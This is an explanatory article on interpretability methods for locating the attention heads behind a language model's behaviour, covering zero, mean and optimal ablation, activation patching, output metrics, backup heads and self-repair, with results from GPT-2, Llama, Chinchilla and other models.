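# Finding the attention heads that matter by perturbation, and how the methods fare across model sizes and families

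## Attention heads and what it means for one to matter

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Each of its layers contains several small units called attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one position in the text to another. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads, but a given behaviour, such as repeating a name or choosing between "he" and "she", may depend on only a few of them. To explain or alter that behaviour, researchers have to find those heads, and they need a way to check that they have found the right ones.

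The main approach is perturbation, in which researchers change what a head contributes while the model runs and measure how the output changes. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. Their prompts differed only in the counts and order of two symbols, and they measured how much the counts shifted the model towards one of two answers. Removing the output of a set of 1 to 12 heads reduced this count effect by 65.5 to 91.6 per cent, depending on how the symbols were ordered. They then removed eight heads, chosen using only symbolic yes/no prompts, while the model did a task in ordinary English that asked which state more reports supported. Mean accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

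### What a head computes

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, each vector is 768 numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the result by an unembedding matrix, which yields a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the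 vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

A single head works as follows. Three learned matrices turn the residual stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how strongly the first should read from the second. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 1.1, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and d for the length of a query vector, the whole computation is:

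A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

head output = A·V·W_O

A is the attention map. In a model that generates text, a mask sets its entries for later positions to zero. The product A·V averages the value vectors, weighted by A, and the output matrix W_O maps the result into the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where a head reads, and the values and W_O determine what it writes. A large entry in A doesn't show what the head writes, and attention weights have turned out to be poor evidence of a head's importance, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

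Textbooks usually present a layer differently. They lay the mixtures r₁, r₂, …, r_H from all H heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues point out that the large matrix splits into blocks O₁, O₂, …, O_H, one for each head, and that

[r₁ r₂ … r_H]·W_O = r₁O₁ + r₂O₂ + … + r_H O_H.

The attention part's output is a sum over heads, so a researcher can remove one head by deleting its term. The other heads in the layer compute the same thing as before, since they all read the same residual stream. Removing a head does affect later layers, because it changes the stream they read. The term has to be deleted before the addition because, as Huang (2026) stresses in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, every number in the layer's output can afterwards contain a share from every head.

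In the original design, multi-head attention (MHA), each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention (GQA), which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GQA*. It divides the query heads of a layer into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and one set of values. A single group gives multi-query attention, and as many groups as heads gives MHA. GQA speeds up text generation because the model has fewer keys and values to load for earlier tokens at each step. In one comparison on translation, summarisation and question answering, a large T5 model with eight groups scored 47.1 on average and took 0.28 seconds per sample, against 47.2 and 1.51 seconds with MHA. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B also uses GQA, and *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) lists 32 query heads in each of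 its 32 layers, with shared keys and values. Each query head still has its own attention map and its own block of the output matrix, so deleting one works as it does in MHA. But changing a key or a value affects every head in the group, so results from MHA models need to be checked again on GQA models.

### The induction head

The induction head has been the standard example since 2021. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the logit of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism with two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the previous token, so the position of the first "sat" contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the later head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and copies it into the prediction.

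Strictly, only the later head of the pair is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues define it by two properties it shows on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that memorised phrases can't help. This definition doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour on ordinary text depends on the head. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, but they describe their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

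### How many candidates there are

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the dimensions of the GPT-2 models, and *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) gives those of Llama 2. The figures for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, come from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), and those for Mistral Large come from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

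| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| GPT2-xl | 48 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |
| Mistral Large | 88 | 96 | 8,448 |

A model with more parameters does not always have more heads. Llama-2-7B has more than four times the parameters of GPT2-xl but fewer heads. Still, the largest of these models has nearly sixty times as many candidate heads as GPT-2 small, and testing each one takes far more compute per prompt.

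### An effect is a difference between two runs

An attention head matters for a behaviour if perturbing the head would change the behaviour. Measuring this requires an outcome measure, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The head's causal effect is the measure with the head perturbed minus the measure with the head left alone, averaged over many prompts. Medical researchers have to compare groups because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues note that with a language model, one can run the same prompt both ways.

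Their example starts with the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The effect of this edit, measured as a proportional change, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find how much of such an effect passes through one component, they kept the original prompt and gave only that component the value it would have had with the edited prompt. For attention heads, they used longer sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and replaced the heads' attention weights. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads in this way matched the effect of changing all 144.

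Even the most influential heads in a model can have small effects individually. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) measured how much patching one head's output changed the probability of the right answer in tasks the model had to infer from examples. The largest average effect of any head was about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

### Total and direct effects

In a graph with three nodes, A, B and C, arrows run from A to B, from A to C, and from C to B. If a researcher changes A and lets everything else respond, B receives a different value from A and also a different value from C, which has reacted to A. The resulting change in B is the total effect of A on B. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes only the value A sends to B and leaves C as it was.

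In a transformer, a head can affect the logits directly or through heads in later layers. Direct effects take little compute to measure because the final residual stream is a sum that includes each head's output. If the model's final rescaling of that sum is held fixed, a head's direct contribution is its output, rescaled and multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a single run is therefore enough to calculate the direct effect of every head. Total effects require a new run for each perturbed head, because the perturbation also changes what later layers compute.

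A head's direct and total effects can differ greatly. The earlier head in the induction pair writes its output at the position of the first "sat", and that output reaches the second "cat" only through the induction head. The earlier head therefore contributes nothing directly to the prediction at the second "cat", yet the prediction depends on it. Lieberum and colleagues found a real case in Chinchilla 70B, in multiple-choice questions. Head 18 of layer 24 had a large total effect on the logit of the correct letter, and nearly all of it came through later heads, to which it supplied information about the correct answer's text. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

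Vig and colleagues' term "indirect effect" can be confusing because, in terms of the three nodes, it means the head's total effect. They treat the edit to the prompt as the cause and the head as the intermediary, so the indirect effect is whatever passes through that head by any later route.

### Necessary, sufficient, or both

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. One experiment copies a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the head's clean output was necessary to maintain it. The reverse experiment copies the head's clean output into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, that output was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first experiment "noising" and the second "denoising",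 and warn that neither result implies the other.

They illustrate this with an invented mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either component breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Denoising only the head doesn't restore the completion, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone does, because its clean value already includes everything upstream.

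If either of two redundant heads can supply the answer, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Disabling one head at a time will therefore make both look unimportant. Researchers have found such backup heads in real models, so a null result from removing a single head is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

Both tests also depend on the choice of prompts. If the clean prompt is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the corrupted one is "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss any component that establishes that the answer is a country, because that component behaves the same way on both prompts.

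A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour; the two heads behind induction are a small example. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers who claim to have found a circuit usually don't claim that it is the smallest such set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires several kinds of evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. Huang ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (one can read the information off its activations), an intervention effect, a task-specific contribution, and a mechanistic role. A drop in performance after a head's removal shows at most an intervention effect, because the model may need that head for every task.

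### Accuracy, cost and transfer

It is hard to establish whether a method finds the right heads, because the correct set is not known for any trained model. Researchers instead check the selected heads on new prompts, against random sets of heads, or against a second method. A method can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Kadem and Zheng put the number of evaluations needed to test every head separately at the number of layers times the number of heads per layer, which is 144 for GPT-2 small and 8,448 for Mistral Large. Huang's complete GPT-2 experiment ran in 199 seconds on one Apple processor without a graphics card. An approximation that needs less compute may be the only practical option in a large model, but it may not pick the same heads.

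A model family is a set of models that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing models within a family holds the recipe roughly constant. Even so, the smaller models may lack the behaviour being studied. Lieberum and colleagues tested Chinchilla models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters on four-option questions, scoring the letter of the answer. The accuracies were 25, 26 and 68 per cent, so only the largest model had a working mechanism to look for.

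A method may work in a second model but find quite different heads there. Head numbers have no meaning outside the model they come from, so comparisons between models have to use roles, depths or proportions. For example, Vig and colleagues found that head 10 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small was among the three with the largest effects on their gender-bias measure, and earlier work had linked the same head to working out what a pronoun refers to. They note that BERT, a differently trained model, has a head highly predictive of such references in layer 5 of its 12. The similarity in role and depth is suggestive, but the BERT finding was about prediction, and only perturbing the BERT head could show whether it plays the same causal role.

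## Removing or replacing one head at a time

The most direct way to find the heads behind a behaviour is to test every head in turn. Such a sweep goes as follows:

1. Choose prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and an output measure such as the logit difference.
2. Run the model normally and record the measure.
3. Run it again with one head's output removed or replaced.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3 and average over the prompts. This is the head's score.
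5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head.
6. Sort the heads by score.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) carried out step 3 by multiplying each head's term in the layer's sum by a number that is normally 1, and setting that number to 0 to remove the head. Most of the difficulty is in steps 1 and 3, because the choice of prompts, measure and replacement can change which heads rank highest.

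### A worked example

Many of these experiments use a task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small. On average across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and the correct name had a probability of 49 per cent.

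The table below starts from those two averages and shows the results of perturbing four imaginary heads on a single sentence. The individual logits are made up, and the probabilities assume the logits of all other tokens stay the same.

| Head perturbed | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Head's score | Probability of "Mary" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.00 | 12.44 | 3.56 | – | 49% |
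| A | 15.10 | 12.50 | 2.60 | −0.96 | 28% |
| B | 16.70 | 12.30 | 4.40 | +0.84 | 66% |
| C | 15.00 | 11.44 | 3.56 | 0.00 | 26% |
| D | 15.99 | 12.44 | 3.55 | −0.01 | 49% |

Head A supports the right answer, since the logit difference falls by 27 per cent without its usual output. Head B works against the right answer. Head C raises the logits of both names equally, which would happen if it signalled only that some name should come next. Head D has almost no effect here.

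GPT-2 small has real counterparts of A and B. Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logits by replacing its contribution with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction, so the researchers named them name movers. The logit difference rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, the "negative name movers", which also attend to the name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

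### Choosing the output measure

In the table, perturbing A or C lowers the probability of "Mary" by about the same amount, although only A affects the choice between the two names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference largely because it cancels out the effect of any head that boosts all names equally.

Probability is also a poor measure for harmful heads. Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on altered sentences and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from the original sentence. The original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered sentences, so no head could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant a drop of about 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability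 by only 0.022, so they missed it, but they did detect it using the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer was already 0.0005, and they detected neither harmful head using probability.

Another problem is that the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The log probability behaves better, but it barely rises once the right answer is the model's top guess.

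Accuracy, which counts how often the model prefers the right name, is cruder still. "Mary" stays ahead of "John" in every row of the table, so all four heads would score zero. Usually many components contribute a little each, and accuracy may miss most of them or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push an answer over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it better suited to confirming a finished circuit than to searching for one.

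Accuracy figures also depend on what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model and task. The first figure compares only two names. The second probably comes from a stricter test, in which the right name must outrank every other token in the vocabulary, though the prompts may also differ.

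### What to put in the head's place

Removing a head always means replacing its output to later layers with some other value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson compare the common replacements, which measure somewhat different things.

| Method | Replacement for the head's output | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the head writes nothing? |
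| Mean ablation | Its average over many prompts | Does the behaviour depend on how the output varies from prompt to prompt? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if the head responds to the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its output on a matched prompt without the key information | Does the head carry that particular information? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without any information from this head? |

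Wang and colleagues point out that setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later components, which may rely on its average output as a kind of constant offset. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead, replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved any signal from the head that a name was repeated. They also averaged only over sentences built from the same template, so that the replacement kept the right grammatical information for each position.

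Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt the model. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A resampled output, for instance, may indicate a different name, and the model may then do worse than if it had no information at all. Their optimal ablation keeps the second effect as small as a constant can make it. If M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its output with the head's value fixed at a, the replacement is

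a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x).

There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested every method on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resample ablation. Most of the loss under the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

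Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of any such method by construction, so these ratios don't show that it ranks components better. Agreement with the ranking from counterfactual ablation is more informative. Counterfactual ablation also avoids most spoofing, but it requires a carefully matched prompt. The rank correlation with it was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation, so zero ablation may produce quite a different list of heads.

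The order of the methods varies in other models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced a random half of the individual numbers that the heads of Mistral 7B compute before the output matrix. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1 per cent to 48.0 with zeros, 49.7 with means and 51.3 with each number's most common value. It fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 with values resampled from runs on random text. But when they replaced 90 per cent of the numbers in RoBERTa, zeros did less damage than means or most common values. These experiments are weak evidence about the ranking of single heads, because they disturbed a large part of the model at once and because resampling from random text is much harsher than resampling from a matched prompt would be.

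Ablating a head also changes where later heads attend, because it alters their queries and keys. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes pattern-preserving ablation, which prevents this. The researchers first run the intact model and save all its attention weights. They then remove the head and make later heads use the saved weights, so the removal can affect only the values those heads read. In their experiments, this method and ordinary zero ablation gave similar results.

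### Restoring and damaging

Activation patching can go in either direction. The sweep in the worked example is a damaging one if the replacement outputs come from a corrupted prompt. To go the other way, the researcher could take "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a mango to" as the corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John". Zhang and Nanda copy a single head's clean output into the corrupted run and score the head by the share of the logit difference (LD) that it restores:

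score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the two prompts give equal and opposite results, so that the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.56 on the clean prompt and −3.56 on the corrupted one. If copying head A's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to −2.60, the score is 0.96/7.12, or about 0.13. A score of 1 would mean that copying the head's output fully restored the clean difference.

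This score can be misleading if a patch breaks the model. If the two names became equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and the score 0.5, even though the patch had given the model no information about the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking each answer's logit separately.

The two directions can give different results, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. Restoring one head has no effect if the behaviour also depends on another, and damaging one has no effect if another can replace it, so a sweep in one direction can miss heads that a sweep in the other finds.

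The corrupted prompt needs as much care as the direction. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda found that this noise interferes with the mechanism. On normal sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they gave the two names similar weights, 0.26 and 0.21. Head 0.10, which helps the model detect the repeated name, also appeared to be harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever a suitable substitute exists, because the model still receives an ordinary sentence.

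### The function-vector score

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* turned the restoring sweep into a test for heads that carry the task itself. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word, and the model has to infer this from examples. The score takes five steps:

1. Collect prompts such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" and keep those that the model answers correctly.
2. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts. Call this average ā.
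3. Shuffle the answers among the examples ("hot: small, big: cold, fast:") and record the probability of the right answer, "slow".
4. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output set to ā, and record the probability again.
5. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the one in step 4. Average the result over the shuffled prompts of each task, and then over the tasks.

In symbols, the score on one shuffled prompt p̃ with right answer y is

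P(y | p̃, head output set to ā) − P(y | p̃).

The averaging in step 2 matters most because it largely cancels out the details of the individual prompts, which all use different words, and leaves what they have in common, such as the task. If ā raises the probability of "slow", the head was probably supplying information about the task rather than about the word "fast".

The researchers took the highest-scoring heads, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, and summed their average outputs to get one "function vector" for each task. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J raised accuracy, averaged over six tasks, from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent on shuffled prompts and from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent on prompts with no examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at one layer instead gave 79.5 and 9.5 per cent respectively. The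 selected heads therefore carry the task in a much more usable form than the whole stream does, though these accuracies count only queries that the model could already answer after ten worked examples.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) calls the high-scoring heads FV heads and averages the score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each. The score is a difference in probability, so it shares that measure's weakness with harmful heads when the right answer starts out unlikely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the logit difference instead. The researchers copy each head's output from a single correctly labelled prompt into the same prompt with shuffled labels, without averaging first. On a task that asks for a word's part of speech, they picked out ten heads in the early and middle layers.

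### The founding experiments

Researchers first removed heads one at a time to find out how many a model could do without. Michel and colleagues tested a model that translates English to French. They set each of the 96 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, to zero in turn and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Only 8 of the heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in half of those cases the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53, from the intact model's score of 36.05. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) repeated the experiment on a summarisation model and found no single head whose removal significantly changed the quality score.

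Michel and colleagues then removed all but the best head in a layer. Most layers needed only one head, but in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, this lowered BLEU by 13.56 points. When they removed heads from across the whole model, they could take out about 20 per cent in the translation model and 40 per cent in BERT before performance dropped noticeably, and beyond that it fell sharply. Ordering the heads for removal by their scores from the one-head sweep worked less well than ordering them by a gradient-based estimate. The effect of removing a head alone seems to be a poor guide to its effect when other heads are missing too.

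Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used training to choose which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued to train the model with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. A stronger penalty closes more gates. For translation from English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On film and television subtitles, which have shorter sentences, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

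The heads that survived longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. Kadem and Zheng's review wrongly lists heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important in this study. The encoder's weights went on changing while the gates closed, and as the number of heads shrank, some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the model needs after adapting, which may be far fewer than it used before.

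Wang and colleagues aimed instead to explain one behaviour from input to output. They began with the heads that affect the logits directly and worked backwards using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its route to a chosen later component. They found four heads that feed into the name movers and steer their attention away from "John". Those four rely on earlier heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The full circuit has 26 heads. When they replaced everything outside it with averages, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, to 87 per cent of the full model's.

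They also reported limits to the explanation. Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by just 5 per cent, because other heads took over their role. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did so when the heads were chosen at random or by whole class. But a deliberate search for bad cases found selections that produced a gap in logit difference as large as 3.09, so the circuit must leave out something that the full model can use.

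The name-mover result changes how one should read the earlier pruning studies. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model, which still fairly describes what they measured. But the model may still use those heads, just as it uses the name movers even though removing them did little harm.

Zhang and Nanda later tried to recover the indirect-object circuit by restoring one head at a time. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary" in the corrupted prompt, every head they detected belonged to the circuit, but they missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first "John" and the original "Mary" instead, nearly every version of the method found all three name movers. The first change alters which name is repeated, while the second alters the names themselves, which the name movers copy.

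## Checks on ablation results: implementation, controls and backup heads

A one-head sweep produces a ranking even when something has gone wrong. The code may have removed something other than the head, or the output measure may already have been at its floor or ceiling. Removing any other head from the same layer might have done as much damage. A head that contributes a lot in the intact model can also score near zero because other parts of the model compensate when it is removed.

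### Removing the right numbers

Researchers usually ablate heads with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts a value inside the model and changes it before the computation continues. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads supplies 64 of the 768 numbers that enter the output matrix, so zeroing the first 64 removes the first head. The matrix also outputs 768 numbers, so the same code runs without an error if the hook is placed after the matrix, but it then deletes part of the combined output of all 12 heads and leaves most of the first head's output in place.

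Huang found the second version in existing code and compared it with the correct one. In the test task, each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the model had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the scores from the two hooks had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap.

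This mistake is easy to catch. Before each full run, Huang's code tests that the hook zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small completed 99.5 per cent of these copying prompts correctly. It got none of the simple additions in the comparison task right, so its accuracy on them could not fall, whichever head Huang removed. Accuracy on copying was near its ceiling, where even a large loss of confidence might not lower it.

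Huang therefore scored heads by the log probability of the right answer, measured in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The average was −0.83 nats for copying (equivalent to a probability of about 44 per cent) and −7.44 nats for addition (about 0.06 per cent). Both figures can still rise or fall.

### Matched controls

The top five heads in any ranking will look important on the prompts used to rank them, so Huang divided the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the heads on one half and measured their effects on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the held-out half, removing one of the chosen five lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66.

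The audit then compared this figure, 0.412 nats, with two kinds of control, each with 1,000 random draws. Sets of five heads from anywhere in the model had a mean effect of 0.029 nats. Sets that excluded the chosen five but had the same number of heads from each layer had a mean of 0.051. No draw of either kind reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow. All these figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang didn't remove the five heads together, so the result doesn't measure their combined effect.

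Ablating the five heads also hurt addition, by about 0.27 nats. The effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on addition, and roughly 8 per cent of the random sets had a gap at least that large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger rerun with 500 prompts per task, in which the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and about 27 per cent of random sets had a gap at least as large (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 the gap was 0.492 nats, and no random set reached it.

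Four of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first two layers (heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0 and head 3 of layer 1), and the fifth is head 0 of layer 11. A head in layer 0 can't be an induction head, since no earlier head feeds into it. The layer-0 heads more likely supply something that many later computations need, which would explain why removing them also hurt performance on addition. Huang used only zero ablation, which may have exaggerated the damage, and tested no model outside the GPT-2 line. Addition is also a weak comparison task, since the model can't do it even when intact.

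Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a stricter specificity test to three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered factual recall and five kinds of computation, such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding clock times. A head's selectivity was the damage to one kind of prompt minus the largest damage to any other kind. A set of five heads passed in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type. For clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, removing the chosen five did 1.875 nats of damage, compared with at most 0.486 on any other kind of prompt. The leading head was again in layer 0, so an early head can pass a specificity test.

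A matched control set can't be formed when the set under test is too large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group included more than half the heads in 17 of the layers, so those layers had too few other heads to form a separate matched set.

### Two redundant heads

Suppose head A raises the logit difference by 2 and the rest of the model raises it by 1. Head B, in a later layer, can raise the logit difference as A does, but writes nothing if A has already raised it.

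| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Logit difference | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | – | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | – | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | – | – | 1 | −2 |

A one-head sweep gives both heads a score of zero, although together they account for two-thirds of the logit difference. B's score is a fair description of what B does in the intact model. A's score is misleading, and A's direct effect of 2 would have exposed the problem. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this mismatch to measure self-repair:

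self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For head A, this is 0 − (−2), or 2.

Testing heads in pairs would also reveal A and B, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and Mistral Large has about 36 million, so testing combinations is practical only within a short list of heads. Quirke removed every subset of each chosen set of five, which takes 31 runs per prompt. One head dominated when Qwen was given arithmetic prompts, while the effect came from the five as a group when Llama was given prompts about the properties of digits. Removing heads together can still fail to show their importance if the model has further backups, as happened with GPT-2 small's three name movers.

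Removing several heads together can change an answer that removing any one of them doesn't, even when no backup head is involved. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model already knows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer on many examples, and on 85.5 per cent of those, removing any single head did not. Removing single heads still lowered the margin of the original answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads' contributions added up, and most were too small to change the answer alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the share of changed answers that no single removal could produce was only 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

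A sweep can also understate a head's own contribution for another reason, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If a head adds 2 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 1.4, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The formula gives a self-repair of 1.4, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Removing both components would still lower the logit by 0.6, their net contribution. The sweep therefore correctly measures how much the model gains from having the head, but understates how much the head itself writes.

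### The size of the effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed. For layers in the middle of the model, the later changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer but did so less after the ablation.

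Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes models robust to missing parts. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of that robustness.

A whole layer is much larger than a head, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't carry over to one-head sweeps. Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with outputs from unrelated text, focusing on the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between heads and between tokens that no single percentage describes it. On average, self-repair undid only part of the damage, though on some tokens the model did better without the head.

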